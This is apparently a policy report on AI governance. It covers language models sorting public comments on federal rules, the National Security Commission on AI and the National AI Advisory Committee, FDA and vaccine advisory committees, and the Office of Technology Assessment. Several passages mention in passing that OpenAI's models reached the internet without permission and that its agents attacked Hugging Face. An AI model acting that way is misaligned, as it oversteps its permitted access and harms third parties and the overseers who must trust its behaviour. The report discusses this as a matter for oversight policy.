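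GPT-5 mini, one of the models tested, opposed a proposal outright in about 5 per cent of its points, compared with 30 per cent for people. It drew on personal experience in 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for people. A large number of such comments would give a legislator many reasonable-sounding requests for clearer definitions and longer deadlines, but hardly any new facts. The test covered only GPT-5 and older or smaller models, so newer ones may do better. Giving GPT-5 facts from other dockets raised its matches from 18 to 25 per cent, which suggests that it mainly lacked information.

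### Agencies that sort comments with AI

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues fear that a tool with the same leanings would summarise 100,000 comments as a list of procedural points and leave out what unions and individuals wrote. The worry is reasonable, but DOCKETBench tests models on writing comments, and these leanings may be weaker when a model summarises other people's arguments.

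Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Models Disagree*. They gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a federal proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the proposal in 91 to 96 per cent of a sample that people had labelled.

The models did much worse at identifying what each comment was about. When they could choose their own labels, all four gave a comment the same theme only 1.4 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 labelled one convenience store worker's comment "small store burden", while Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both are fair readings, but an official will think about a different problem depending on which label they receive. When the models had to choose from 17 categories developed by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent, and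 the models chose the right category between 41 and 70 per cent of the time.

The models were therefore best at counting supporters and opponents, but fake comments make those counts worthless. They were unreliable at sorting arguments, which remain useful even when a docket is flooded with fake comments. People also disagree about themes, and the study's one human reader changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' versions. The study covers a single docket, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

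Najera and colleagues recommend running several models, keeping all their labels, and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. This takes less work than reading every comment. The recommendation matters more for a law on frontier AI, because an agency would probably sort the comments with a model made by a company the law covers. Using AI to sort comments may also carry legal risk. Former federal officials warned in August 2026 that courts could overturn actions in which agencies had used AI (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)).

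### What the remedies cost genuine commenters

Checking that commenters exist would not have stopped the industry's campaign in 2017, because many of the names belonged to real people. Agencies would need to check that the named person sent the comment, for instance by emailing them a confirmation link. This takes a genuine commenter a minute, but it would exclude some people without email unless the agency also accepts letters.

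Requiring people to publish their names would have much greater drawbacks. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *GSA Moving to Deal with Mass and Fake Comments* summarises a discussion in which panellists pointed out that people can have good reasons to stay anonymous, and that each agency weighs truthful identification against wide participation. For example, an engineer who wants to describe a failed safety test at an AI company could have good reason to stay anonymous. The agency could confirm the engineer's identity privately and publish the comment without a name.

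Banning AI-written text would be a mistake. Many people use a language model to help them write, especially in a second language, and detection is unreliable. A California bill would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's open meeting laws. The bill seems sensible, but it would do little to stop a company from sending emails in the names of real people.

Software can group identical or nearly identical comments so that staff read each version once. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests counting duplicates as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. People who sincerely join a campaign lose little, because an official still reads their argument. Grouping by wording will work less well as AI makes it easy to word every letter differently. Staff could group comments by argument instead, but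 the four models disagreed on that task.

Agencies can also ignore how many comments they receive, since US rulemaking law doesn't require them to consider the number, as Marcum and Paine note. This disadvantages people who have a strong view but no technical evidence to offer, such as most of the artists who wrote to the White House about copyright. Their views would still show up in a survey, which a campaign cannot flood.

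Narrow questions would probably help most with frontier AI. An agency could ask every developer what Casar asked OpenAI, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission. Nobody can answer that with a form letter, and if a company gives a false answer, legislators know whom to call as a witness. But narrow questions discourage people who know about a problem the agency didn't think to ask about. Caputo similarly worries that using AI to help people structure their comments might push unusual concerns into preset categories, and suggests still accepting comments in any form.

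## Two federal AI advisory bodies: the National Security Commission on AI and the National AI Advisory Committee

Anyone can comment on a docket, and staff then have to work out which comments are genuine and useful. For an appointed body, officials choose the members first, and the members work together for a year or more before giving joint advice. Congress has created several such bodies for AI. Two of them are useful to compare because leading members of Congress chose most of the members of one, while a cabinet secretary chose the members of the other.

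### A commission that Congress appointed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through its annual defence act. Like other congressional commissions, it was temporary and reported to Congress, but it also reported to the President. The act required it to review advances in AI and recommend what the government should do about them for national security.

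The National Security Commission on AI had 15 members. The defence secretary appointed two, the commerce secretary appointed one, and the chairs and ranking members (the most senior members of the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed the other twelve. The committees included the Armed Services committees of both houses, which write the annual defence act.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Four other members worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research labs and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud. All four companies sell computing services to the government. Most of the other members came from research institutes, universities, investment firms or earlier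 careers in government. Nobody came from a civil liberties group. The member with the closest background was probably Mignon Clyburn, a former FCC commissioner with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations.

NSCAI's members kept their other jobs, meeting in full every other month and in working groups every month. They had a full-time staff and $10 million from the Pentagon's budget, and agencies lent them civilian and military personnel. In a letter in NSCAI's *Final Report*, the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, wrote that the commission had consulted hundreds of people and received "countless briefings", some of them classified. Few outside experts could have got the classified briefings, and a public comment docket could not have supplied them.

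The National Security Commission on AI closed its meetings to the public for more than a year. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without announcing the meetings in the *Federal Register*.

### EPIC's lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself in September. It also asked to attend the meetings. The commission acknowledged the second request but did not otherwise respond, and after 16 days EPIC sued.

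The first question was whether the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, applied to the commission. The government argued that it didn't because the commission was not an "agency" as the act defines the term. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission was an agency. The records law covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in almost those words. In the same defence act, Congress had exempted a commission on cyberspace from the records law, and McFadden inferred that it would have exempted this one too if it had wanted to.

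The second question was whether FACA, the law that requires advisory committees to meet in public, also applied. The government argued that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. It also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, and FACA exempts committees made up entirely of such employees. McFadden rejected both arguments in June 2020, in his second opinion in the case. He held that the two laws can apply together because one covers existing records and FACA covers future meetings. He also held that the commissioners were temporary employees because the commission was temporary, and that their work was too irregular to count as part-time. He cited an earlier court's warning that an agency could otherwise escape FACA by putting private citizens on the payroll for a few days.

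He ruled that the commission had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers. The first public meeting took place on 20 July (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020). Levine pointed out that the rulings came early enough to matter, since Congress had extended the commission's life to October 2021 (*Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The government and EPIC settled the rest of the case in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

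EPIC lists 14 releases of records by the commission between January 2020 and February 2021. They contain working group papers, drafts and emails from five members, including Schmidt. Some show where the commission's ideas came from. One outside presentation, on AI in the workplace, endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants and named a commercial product. An email exchange concerned a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised European privacy law, but the commission blacked out the names of the people who wrote it. EPIC (2020) also found that an early 2019 briefing on best practice for advisory commissions contained no advice on transparency or public participation.

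These records helped outsiders check the commission's work, but they arrived late. EPIC received papers from the July 2019 meeting in April 2020, after the interim report had come out. The public meetings also had limits. In 2020 the commissioners unanimously approved 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*, apparently at the first public meeting. They had probably settled any disagreements beforehand in working groups.

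In March 2021, the commission's leaders told two House subcommittees in their *Joint Written Testimony* that they had "operated in a transparent manner" over the past two years (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021). But the commission's meetings were closed to outsiders for most of the first of those years, and it opened them only after losing in court.

### Nineteen recommendations in one act

The commission wrote its advice in a form that Congress could use. It published its first recommendations in March 2020 and planned to add more every quarter, citing "the pace of AI development". NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a table of the funding needed and an appendix of draft legislative language. Committee staff could copy a clause from the appendix into a bill and edit it, which they could not do with the Senate's 2024 roadmap.

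The defence act for the 2021 fiscal year became law on 1 January 2021, nine months after those first recommendations. Tara Rigler, a former commission spokesperson, told The Batch that the act incorporated 19 of the recommendations (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). These included testing recruits' aptitude for computing, funding AI research outside defence and training personnel staff to recruit AI specialists. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported the commission's figure as "over 19", with others under consideration for the next year's act.

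The Batch also wrote that more than 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations. This can't be right, since Congress passed fewer than a hundred laws that year.

The figure of 19 comes from the commission, which had an interest in a high count. It doesn't show how many of the provisions Congress would have passed anyway, and attempts to trace public comments into the AI Action Plan have the same problem. But the evidence that the commission influenced legislation is stronger, because it supplied bill text and its members and staff were in regular contact with the people writing the act.

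After submitting the final report in March 2021, the commission spent its last six months promoting it. According to Defense Daily, Bajraktari said this would give time to "socialize" the recommendations and see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out. The largest request, the $32 billion a year for research that came up again in Schumer's forums, did not become law.

### Schmidt's investments

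In December 2022, Warren (2022) wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, about reports by CNBC and the news site Protocol on Schmidt's investments. According to Protocol, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and in Duality Technologies, which won contracts with a Pentagon research agency while he chaired the commission. CNBC found that he had also personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI.

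The chairman of a commission that urged the government to spend much more on AI therefore stood to gain if it did. Warren called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether the Pentagon had known about the Beacon investment, waived any ethics rules for him, or told him to step back from any decision.

Schmidt has a reasonable defense. CNBC also reported that there was no indication he had broken ethics rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them. He had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government, as Warren acknowledged, and the records that EPIC obtained show he filed a 38-page ethics form. Congress had also chosen technology executives on purpose, and anyone who knows the industry well is likely to have money in it.

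But disclosure to an ethics office doesn't help a legislator who reads the recommendations without knowing what their lead author owns. The recusal rule is also too narrow for this kind of work. Members of Pentagon advisory boards must stay out of "particular matters" that affect their finances, such as a contract with a company they own. A proposal to double federal spending on AI research is probably too broad for the rule to cover, although it could be worth far more to an investor than such a contract. Warren's own bill would have made agencies publish ethics and recusal information for committee members.

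The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, also accused Schmidt in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* of pursuing business ties with China's AI industry while warning Americans about it. If this is true, some of his investments were at odds with his advice. That makes it harder to argue that he shaped the advice to fit his investments, but Congress should still have known about those ties.

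When the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt fund, as EPIC noted. FACA does not cover private organisations that offer their views to Congress, so the same people could continue much of their work without holding open meetings.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The defence act that took up the 19 recommendations also contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created the National AI Advisory Committee. Unlike the Commission, the committee was meant to last. The commerce secretary sets it up and appoints its members after consulting the White House science office and several other departments. It advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House unit that coordinates federal work on AI. Its subjects include American competitiveness, the workforce,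 research funding, and accountability and legal rights.

The commerce secretary appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a non-profit that works on bias in AI, chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. The others came from companies, universities, unions and non-profits, and included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Bajraktari from Schmidt's new organisation. The committee followed FACA from the beginning and met in public.

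Its members published a great deal. NIST's *NAIAC* lists 19 papers of recommendations between August 2023 and September 2024. It also lists 14 other documents, such as annual reports, findings and records of discussions. Many concern the government's own use of AI, especially by the police. The papers closest to frontier AI are these:

- a statement on AI and existential risk and a set of findings on potential future risks (both October 2023)
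- a recommendation on monitoring emerging risks through adverse event reporting (November 2023)
- a recommendation on setting up the AI Safety Institute at NIST (December 2023)
- findings and recommendations on AI safety (May 2024).

The paper on adverse events came out more than two and a half years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time of the break-in, there was still no federal duty to report such an incident to Congress. The recommendation on the AI Safety Institute came about a month after the government announced the institute, so the committee could work quickly once its members were in place.

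However, its advice depended on the President. In November 2023 the committee published a statement supporting President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which set more than 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Eight days later the members voted for a draft report to the new administration. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) summarised the draft. The members now put competitiveness and innovation first among five priorities, but they still wanted more funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, and public testing guidelines that would set baselines for model security.

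The committee also suggested that the White House science office ask the public for its priorities on AI and promise a national strategy in response. Nine days after the vote, the office opened the Action Plan docket. The committee deserves little credit for this, because Trump had ordered the plan five days before the vote. The administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

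In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the National AI Advisory Committee as one of ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bases this description mostly on laws, charters and websites, so it covers what the committee is supposed to do but not whether it was meeting.

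NIST updated its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to the page, no meetings were scheduled, and anyone who wanted the members' names had to email for them. NIST was still accepting nominations and mentioned that members might advise on topics in the Action Plan. It now links to internet archive copies of the committee's old papers, which had been on a White House website. The committee still existed in law, but a legislator who wanted independent advice on the incident that week would have found no sign that it was working.

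### Did secrecy make the commission more influential?

| | National Security Commission on AI | National AI Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed members | Committee leaders in Congress (12) and two cabinet secretaries (3) | Commerce secretary |
| Whom it advised | President and Congress | President and a White House office |
| From its law to its start | 7 months | 15 months |
| From its start to its first recommendations or annual report | 12 months | 13 months |
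| Meetings | Closed until July 2020, then public | Public |
| Recommendations in law | 19 in one act, by its own count | No published count |
| State in 2026 | Closed in October 2021 | No meetings scheduled in July |

Here "start" means the first full meeting for the commission and the founding for the committee. Once their members were appointed, the two bodies took about the same time to give substantial advice, so closed meetings did not make the commission noticeably faster. The commission gave advice sooner because officials appointed its members in about half the time.

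The less open body had more effect on legislation. Secrecy might explain this, since members can speak more freely and change their minds without embarrassment. Congress also drafts most of its defence act in spring and early summer, so many of the 19 recommendations were probably made before the first public meeting.

The commission's later record counts against this explanation. While its meetings were closed, it delivered its initial and interim reports late. After it was required to open them, it approved the final report on 1 March 2021, the day it was due, and other recommendations went into the next year's defence act. This single before-and-after comparison can't prove that openness was harmless, because the staff also had more experience by then, but there is no sign that it did damage. Classified briefings could continue, since FACA lets a committee close a session for national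 security.

The Senate's 2023 AI forums were more secretive than the commission had been by the end of its work, and very little of what they recommended became law.

Appointment by Congress is a better explanation, though not a complete one. Legislators who hand a technical subject to an agency cannot foresee all the effects, but the affected groups often can. In *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001), political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright argue that Congress can use seats on an advisory committee to make sure the agency keeps learning what these groups know. They studied the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that its membership broadly reflected the groups that had been active when Congress wrote the drinking water law.

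The commission fits this account fairly well. The committee leaders who appointed most of its members wanted to know what the technology industry and the defence establishment knew, and they got advice from people they already trusted. The weakness of this method is that a group absent when Congress writes the law may get no seat. Nobody on the commission represented the people whom the military or police would monitor with AI, and EPIC had to go to court to learn what the commission was doing.

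The House task force of 2024 shows that congressional appointment is not enough. Its members were legislators, but they finished just before the Congress ended. The commission had three other advantages: draft bill text, a paid staff that could spend months following up, and a defence act that Congress passes every year. The National AI Advisory Committee lacked most of these. It also advised a President who could lose interest or be replaced by one who disagreed with its earlier advice.

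Influence is also a poor measure of reliability. Neither body could force a company to hand over records. McFadden saw no sign that the commission had subpoena or contempt powers. Congress mostly adopted the commission's advice on research money, recruitment and organisation, which experienced officials can judge for themselves. It is harder to judge how dangerous an unreleased model is or how well its safeguards work, and neither body had the means to do so alone.

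### A new commission in six months

In October 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called for Congress to create a new AI commission quickly and give it six months to make its first report. Zoë Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration. She wants both parties involved. The members would be leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and business, including AI developers.

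The commission would answer four questions. What should the federal government's role be, and what abilities does it need to build? What are the duties of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them? How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks? Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China? Without waiting for the answers, Baird would require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews.

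Six months is optimistic. Congress gave the National Security Commission on AI almost the same deadline, 180 days, for its initial report, and the commission missed it. Its first full meeting was almost seven months after its law passed. The National AI Advisory Committee took more than twice as long to start. Baird hopes the new Congress will be ready to act by spring 2027. Even if Congress passed the law on its first day in January and the appointments took no time, a six-month report would not arrive until July.

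Baird's best example of speed was a task force on sharing intelligence after the 11 September attacks, convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, a private charity that she ran at the time. It produced a detailed plan within six months, and agencies began to carry it out. But a private group needs no statute or appointments, and the plan entered the law only after the official 9/11 Commission had taken it up over the next 20 months. A similar approach for AI may be to start a private or university group now and give its work to a commission later.

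Putting sitting committee leaders on the commission is a strength of the proposal because they could turn its advice into bills. It could also delay the commission's work, since they are among the busiest people in Congress and some will change posts after an election.

The experience of the two earlier bodies suggests several additions. The deadline should run from the law's passage, and any leader who doesn't appoint someone by a set date should lose the seat. The law should say whether FACA applies, since the law creating the last commission didn't, which led to an eight-month court fight before its meetings opened. AI developers on the commission should publish their financial interests, not just file them. Above all, a commission on frontier AI needs staff who can test models and the power to subpoena company records, or its members will depend on the developers among them for the facts.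 Baird asks what information companies should share with the government in future, but the commission would need some of that information to write its first report.

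## Drug and vaccine advisory committees: conflicts of interest and the power to dismiss

Neither of the two AI advisory bodies could check what a company told it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, can check a company's data, and it shares its findings with advisory committees that meet in public. Researchers have measured how much members' financial ties affect their votes. Members also depend on the officials who appoint them. In June 2025, the health secretary dismissed an entire vaccine committee at another health agency.

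### How an FDA committee reaches a vote

The FDA had 33 advisory committees at the start of 2025, according to *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The FDA picks the members, mostly doctors and scientists who work outside the agency, and decides when a committee meets and what to ask it.

The FDA usually asks the committee a narrow question, such as whether the trials show that a drug works for a certain disease, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. By then the company has sent the FDA the results for each patient. FDA statisticians rerun the analyses, and inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare their records with what the company submitted. The company and the FDA normally each write a briefing document, and the FDA publishes both at least two days before the meeting.

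At the meeting, company and agency staff present their cases and members question them. Anyone may apply to speak in a public session of at least an hour. Members then vote at the same time, so nobody can wait to see how a colleague votes. The FDA puts each member's vote on the record, and members explain their reasons in turn. The vote is advisory, so the FDA can decide otherwise.

A committee member can therefore dispute a company's reading of a trial without wondering whether the company left out patients. Guests at the Senate's AI forums had no such assurance about one another's figures.

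An advisory committee is a weaker check when the agency and the company work too closely. In 2020 the FDA and the drug maker Biogen wrote a joint briefing document on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, instead of separate ones. But the file also contained a critical review by an FDA statistician. Ten committee members voted that Biogen's one favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, none voted that it could, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 anyway, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

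Committee members must report their investments, grants and consulting work to the FDA before a meeting. Federal law bars them from matters that affect their own finances, but the FDA can grant a waiver if it needs a member's expertise badly enough, and it publishes the waivers. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the limit in 2012. The rule works better for these committees than it did for Eric Schmidt at the National Security Commission on AI, because a vote on one company's drug plainly affects that company's shareholders.

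### What financial ties do to votes

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined the records of 221 meetings that 16 committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1 per cent of members stepped aside. The researchers found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and votes in a drug's favour. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the overall result at any meeting. Several of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, which campaigns against such conflicts, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect.

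Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a much larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members tied only to the company whose drug was under review from those also tied to its competitors. The table converts the paper's odds ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

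| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board of that company only | 4.97 times | 83% |
| To the company and its competitors | No significant difference | About 50% |

Serving on a single company's advisory board therefore had a very large association with a member's vote, while having a mixture of clients had none that she could detect. Someone who works for several rivals may have little reason to favour one of them. But a company may also invite people onto its board because they already think well of its drugs, and voting records can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an official choosing members would do well to ask whom each candidate works for, because the number of ties doesn't show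 whether they are all to one company.

The FDA departed from its advisory committees' recommendations 22 per cent of the time, according to *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019). In about three-quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter than the committee. Agency staff, who cannot hold shares in drug companies, thus acted as a second check on outside advisers who could.

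The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a committee. It consulted committees on 55 per cent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021, according to a 2022 study in *Health Affairs* that Abrams cites.

### Seventeen dismissals

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on vaccines since 1964. Unlike an FDA committee's votes, its recommendations have legal effects. For example, most private insurers must pay in full for vaccines the committee recommends. The health secretary appoints its members.

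On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest and the need to restore public trust. Two days later he announced the first replacements. The account of what followed comes mainly from Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a federal district court ruling in Massachusetts.

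Choosing members had previously taken about two years. The CDC emailed 30 medical and professional organisations and many other contacts for names, collected references and ethics forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy chose new members less than four months after taking office. His department published no request for nominations and ignored the committee's year-round application process. He also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that review the evidence before a vote, calling the organisations "special interest groups".

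The new committee voted for three changes that the lawsuit challenges:

- In June 2025 it recommended ending the use of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September it stopped recommending the COVID-19 vaccine routinely and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted eight to three to do much the same for the hepatitis B vaccine in newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

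The CDC adopted all three. In January 2026 the government also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, without consulting the committee. This saved it from having to defend the change in a public meeting. It can't have been avoiding hostile advisers, because Kennedy's department had by then chosen every member.

### A court applies the balance rule

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, at first over an earlier change to COVID-19 vaccine advice. In November they added a challenge to the committee's membership, relying on FACA's requirement that a committee be "fairly balanced".

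The government replied that all the members held advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the medical groups were likely to win. He accepted that many members were experts in their own fields. But the committee's charter calls for expertise in vaccines, immunisation or public health, and he found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both shortly before his appointment.

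Murphy treated competence as part of balance, reasoning that people without the relevant expertise can't represent the range of opinion among those who have it. This makes the balance rule harder to evade, because an official could otherwise satisfy it by appointing unqualified people who disagree with one another. It also risks leaving judges to decide who counts as an expert. Murphy had little evidence beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, because the government offered nothing else, and he conceded that fuller evidence might show some members to be better qualified.

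He also relied on the health department's own documents, including a plan describing what a balanced committee would look like. Federal regulations stopped requiring such plans in December 2025. Without one, it will be harder to prove in court that an agency broke its own standards.

Murphy suspended the three votes, the January schedule and 13 of the 15 appointments. The other two members had joined after the medical groups filed their request, so he assumed they were qualified. He had faulted the experience of nine of the 13 people he suspended, but not the other four.

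### A committee that cannot meet

The government appealed only the part about the 13 appointments, so the suspension of the votes and of the new childhood schedule stands while the rest of the case goes on. The government's lawyers wrote in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

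An appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three judges questioned how Murphy had written his order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The medical groups' lawyer answered that keeping the 13 off the committee protected public health. By late October, Georgetown Law's list of filings in the appeal, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, showed no ruling.

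The committee had not met since March. It had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third, planned for late October. The government says that the committee lacks the members it needs to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines, and that a court might block any new ones. Murphy expected the lack of members to be a problem. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* noted that he asked in his order how a committee could meet "without nearly the entirety of its membership".

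The balance rule stopped a committee that probably broke the law, but only nine months after the dismissals, when the CDC had already acted on all three votes. The rule did not restore good advice, because a court can suspend unqualified members but only the official who appointed them can choose qualified replacements.

### How many committees have closed

The vaccine committee kept its name and charter, but the health department closed many others. Abrams found that the department had 273 advisory committees in January 2025, more than any other department, and ended 75 of them (27 per cent) during the year. Of these, 49 belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and most of those judged grant applications, so the total overstates how much policy advice the government lost. According to Bloomberg Law, panels outside FACA took over much of the grant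 work.

One of the smaller losses, an NIH committee on emerging biotechnology, is relevant to AI. The committee had run since 1975, when scientists had just learned to splice genes, and gave experts and the public a place to discuss the safety and ethics of new techniques before they were in common use. The department closed it in June 2025 to save money.

About 160 advisory committees closed across the federal government in the 2025 fiscal year. Bloomberg Law's records, which go back to 1997, show an average of 39 closures and 47 openings a year. The Trump administration had opened six committees by late October 2025. In July 2026, NPR (2026) put the number of committees terminated or suspended at more than 100, a looser count that is consistent with the higher one.

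An administration can also weaken a committee without closing it. Abrams gives several examples from the health department:

- The NIH director dismissed his whole senior advisory committee in June 2025, many of them partway through seven-year terms, and had named no replacements by February 2026.
- The task force that recommends screening tests and other preventive care had not met in person for a year by March 2026.
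- The autism committee met once in 2025, although its charter requires two meetings. At least eight of the 21 members appointed in January 2026 support the disproved theory that vaccines cause autism.

The FDA's committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 in 2024, counting a joint meeting once for each committee involved. The FDA also held its own "expert panels", which don't follow FACA. At one on hormone treatment for the menopause, the public could not testify, the FDA provided no background papers, and nobody recorded the speakers' conflicts of interest. The FDA later removed most of the boxed warnings from oestrogen products. Critics said it had picked speakers who already wanted them removed. Even when people can watch such a panel, it resembles a closed expert forum more than an advisory committee, because outsiders can't see the evidence or respond to it.

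Public Citizen regularly testifies at FDA committee meetings and opposes the administration's health policy, and its report has a strong point of view. But its counts come from government databases and calendars, and its total for the health department is consistent with Bloomberg Law's finding that the department accounted for nearly half of all closures.

One argument for letting a new government choose its own advisers is that voters elect a president to change policy. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that conservative presidents have often used committees as a counterweight to career officials, which he thought made the mass closures puzzling. The argument supports appointing qualified people who share the president's outlook, but not people who don't know the subject.

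### What an AI committee could copy

A committee could answer a narrow question and record each member's vote and reasons at almost no cost. For frontier AI, it could vote on whether a developer's tests show that its model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Legislators would learn more from the members' reasons than they did in 2023 from asking each guest for a probability of disaster.

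The FDA's access to data is much harder to copy. Companies hand patient records to the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval. No US agency has that power over frontier developers, so OpenAI could decide which transcripts the METR researchers saw. If Congress gave an agency the power to demand access, some claims would be easier to check than in medicine, because government staff could rerun many tests of a model in days, while a drug trial can take years to repeat. Staff would find it harder to check what happened during training, because they would depend on the company's own logs.

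FDA committees also review a fixed product. Members vote on the same drug that patients will take, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by the time a committee meets. An AI committee would therefore need members already in place and tests that staff can repeat on each new version. The vaccine committee used to spend two years on recruitment, which would be far too long for a new body, though a standing committee could recruit for future vacancies while it works.

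Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage in AI than in medicine. Many academics who study frontier models depend on developers for money or computing power, and even METR used free credits in its investigation of OpenAI. Excluding everyone with a tie could leave out most of the people who understand the systems. Pham-Kanter's results suggest excluding advisers who work only for the company under review and accepting some who have several clients. That could work for a vote on a single model, but it would not work for a vote on a law. Drug companies compete for the same patients, so an adviser's ties can offset each other, but AI developers may all want a weaker testing rule, in which case ties to several of them would reinforce each other.

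In AI, too, the official who appoints a committee can remake it. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its entire main advisory council, including the investor Marc Andreessen, in January 2025 and later appointed him to the new one, according to Bloomberg Law. His firm had asked the White House to leave AI developers alone until there was evidence of harm. The commerce secretary appoints the National AI Advisory Committee, which had no meetings scheduled in July 2026.

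Fixed terms didn't protect the NIH advisers, and a charter didn't protect the vaccine committee. Dividing the appointments, as Congress did for the National Security Commission on AI, would probably protect members better, because no single official could fill every seat. A law could also require the agency to fill vacancies within a set time and keep existing members until their replacements are appointed. These protections matter most if the committee's findings have legal effects, such as when its vote decides which models need testing before release, because an official could then change the rule by changing the members.

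When the US government changed its vaccine advice, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule. Vaccine experts can do this because much of the evidence is in medical journals. Experts dismissed from an AI committee would find it harder to publish independent advice because they would lose access to the companies' records.

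## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). They studied subjects including energy, medicine, oil tankers and nuclear weapons for congressional committees. OTA answered to a board of 12 legislators, six from each party, so neither party could remake it alone. By contrast, a health secretary could dismiss the whole vaccine committee in 2025 because the secretary appoints every member.

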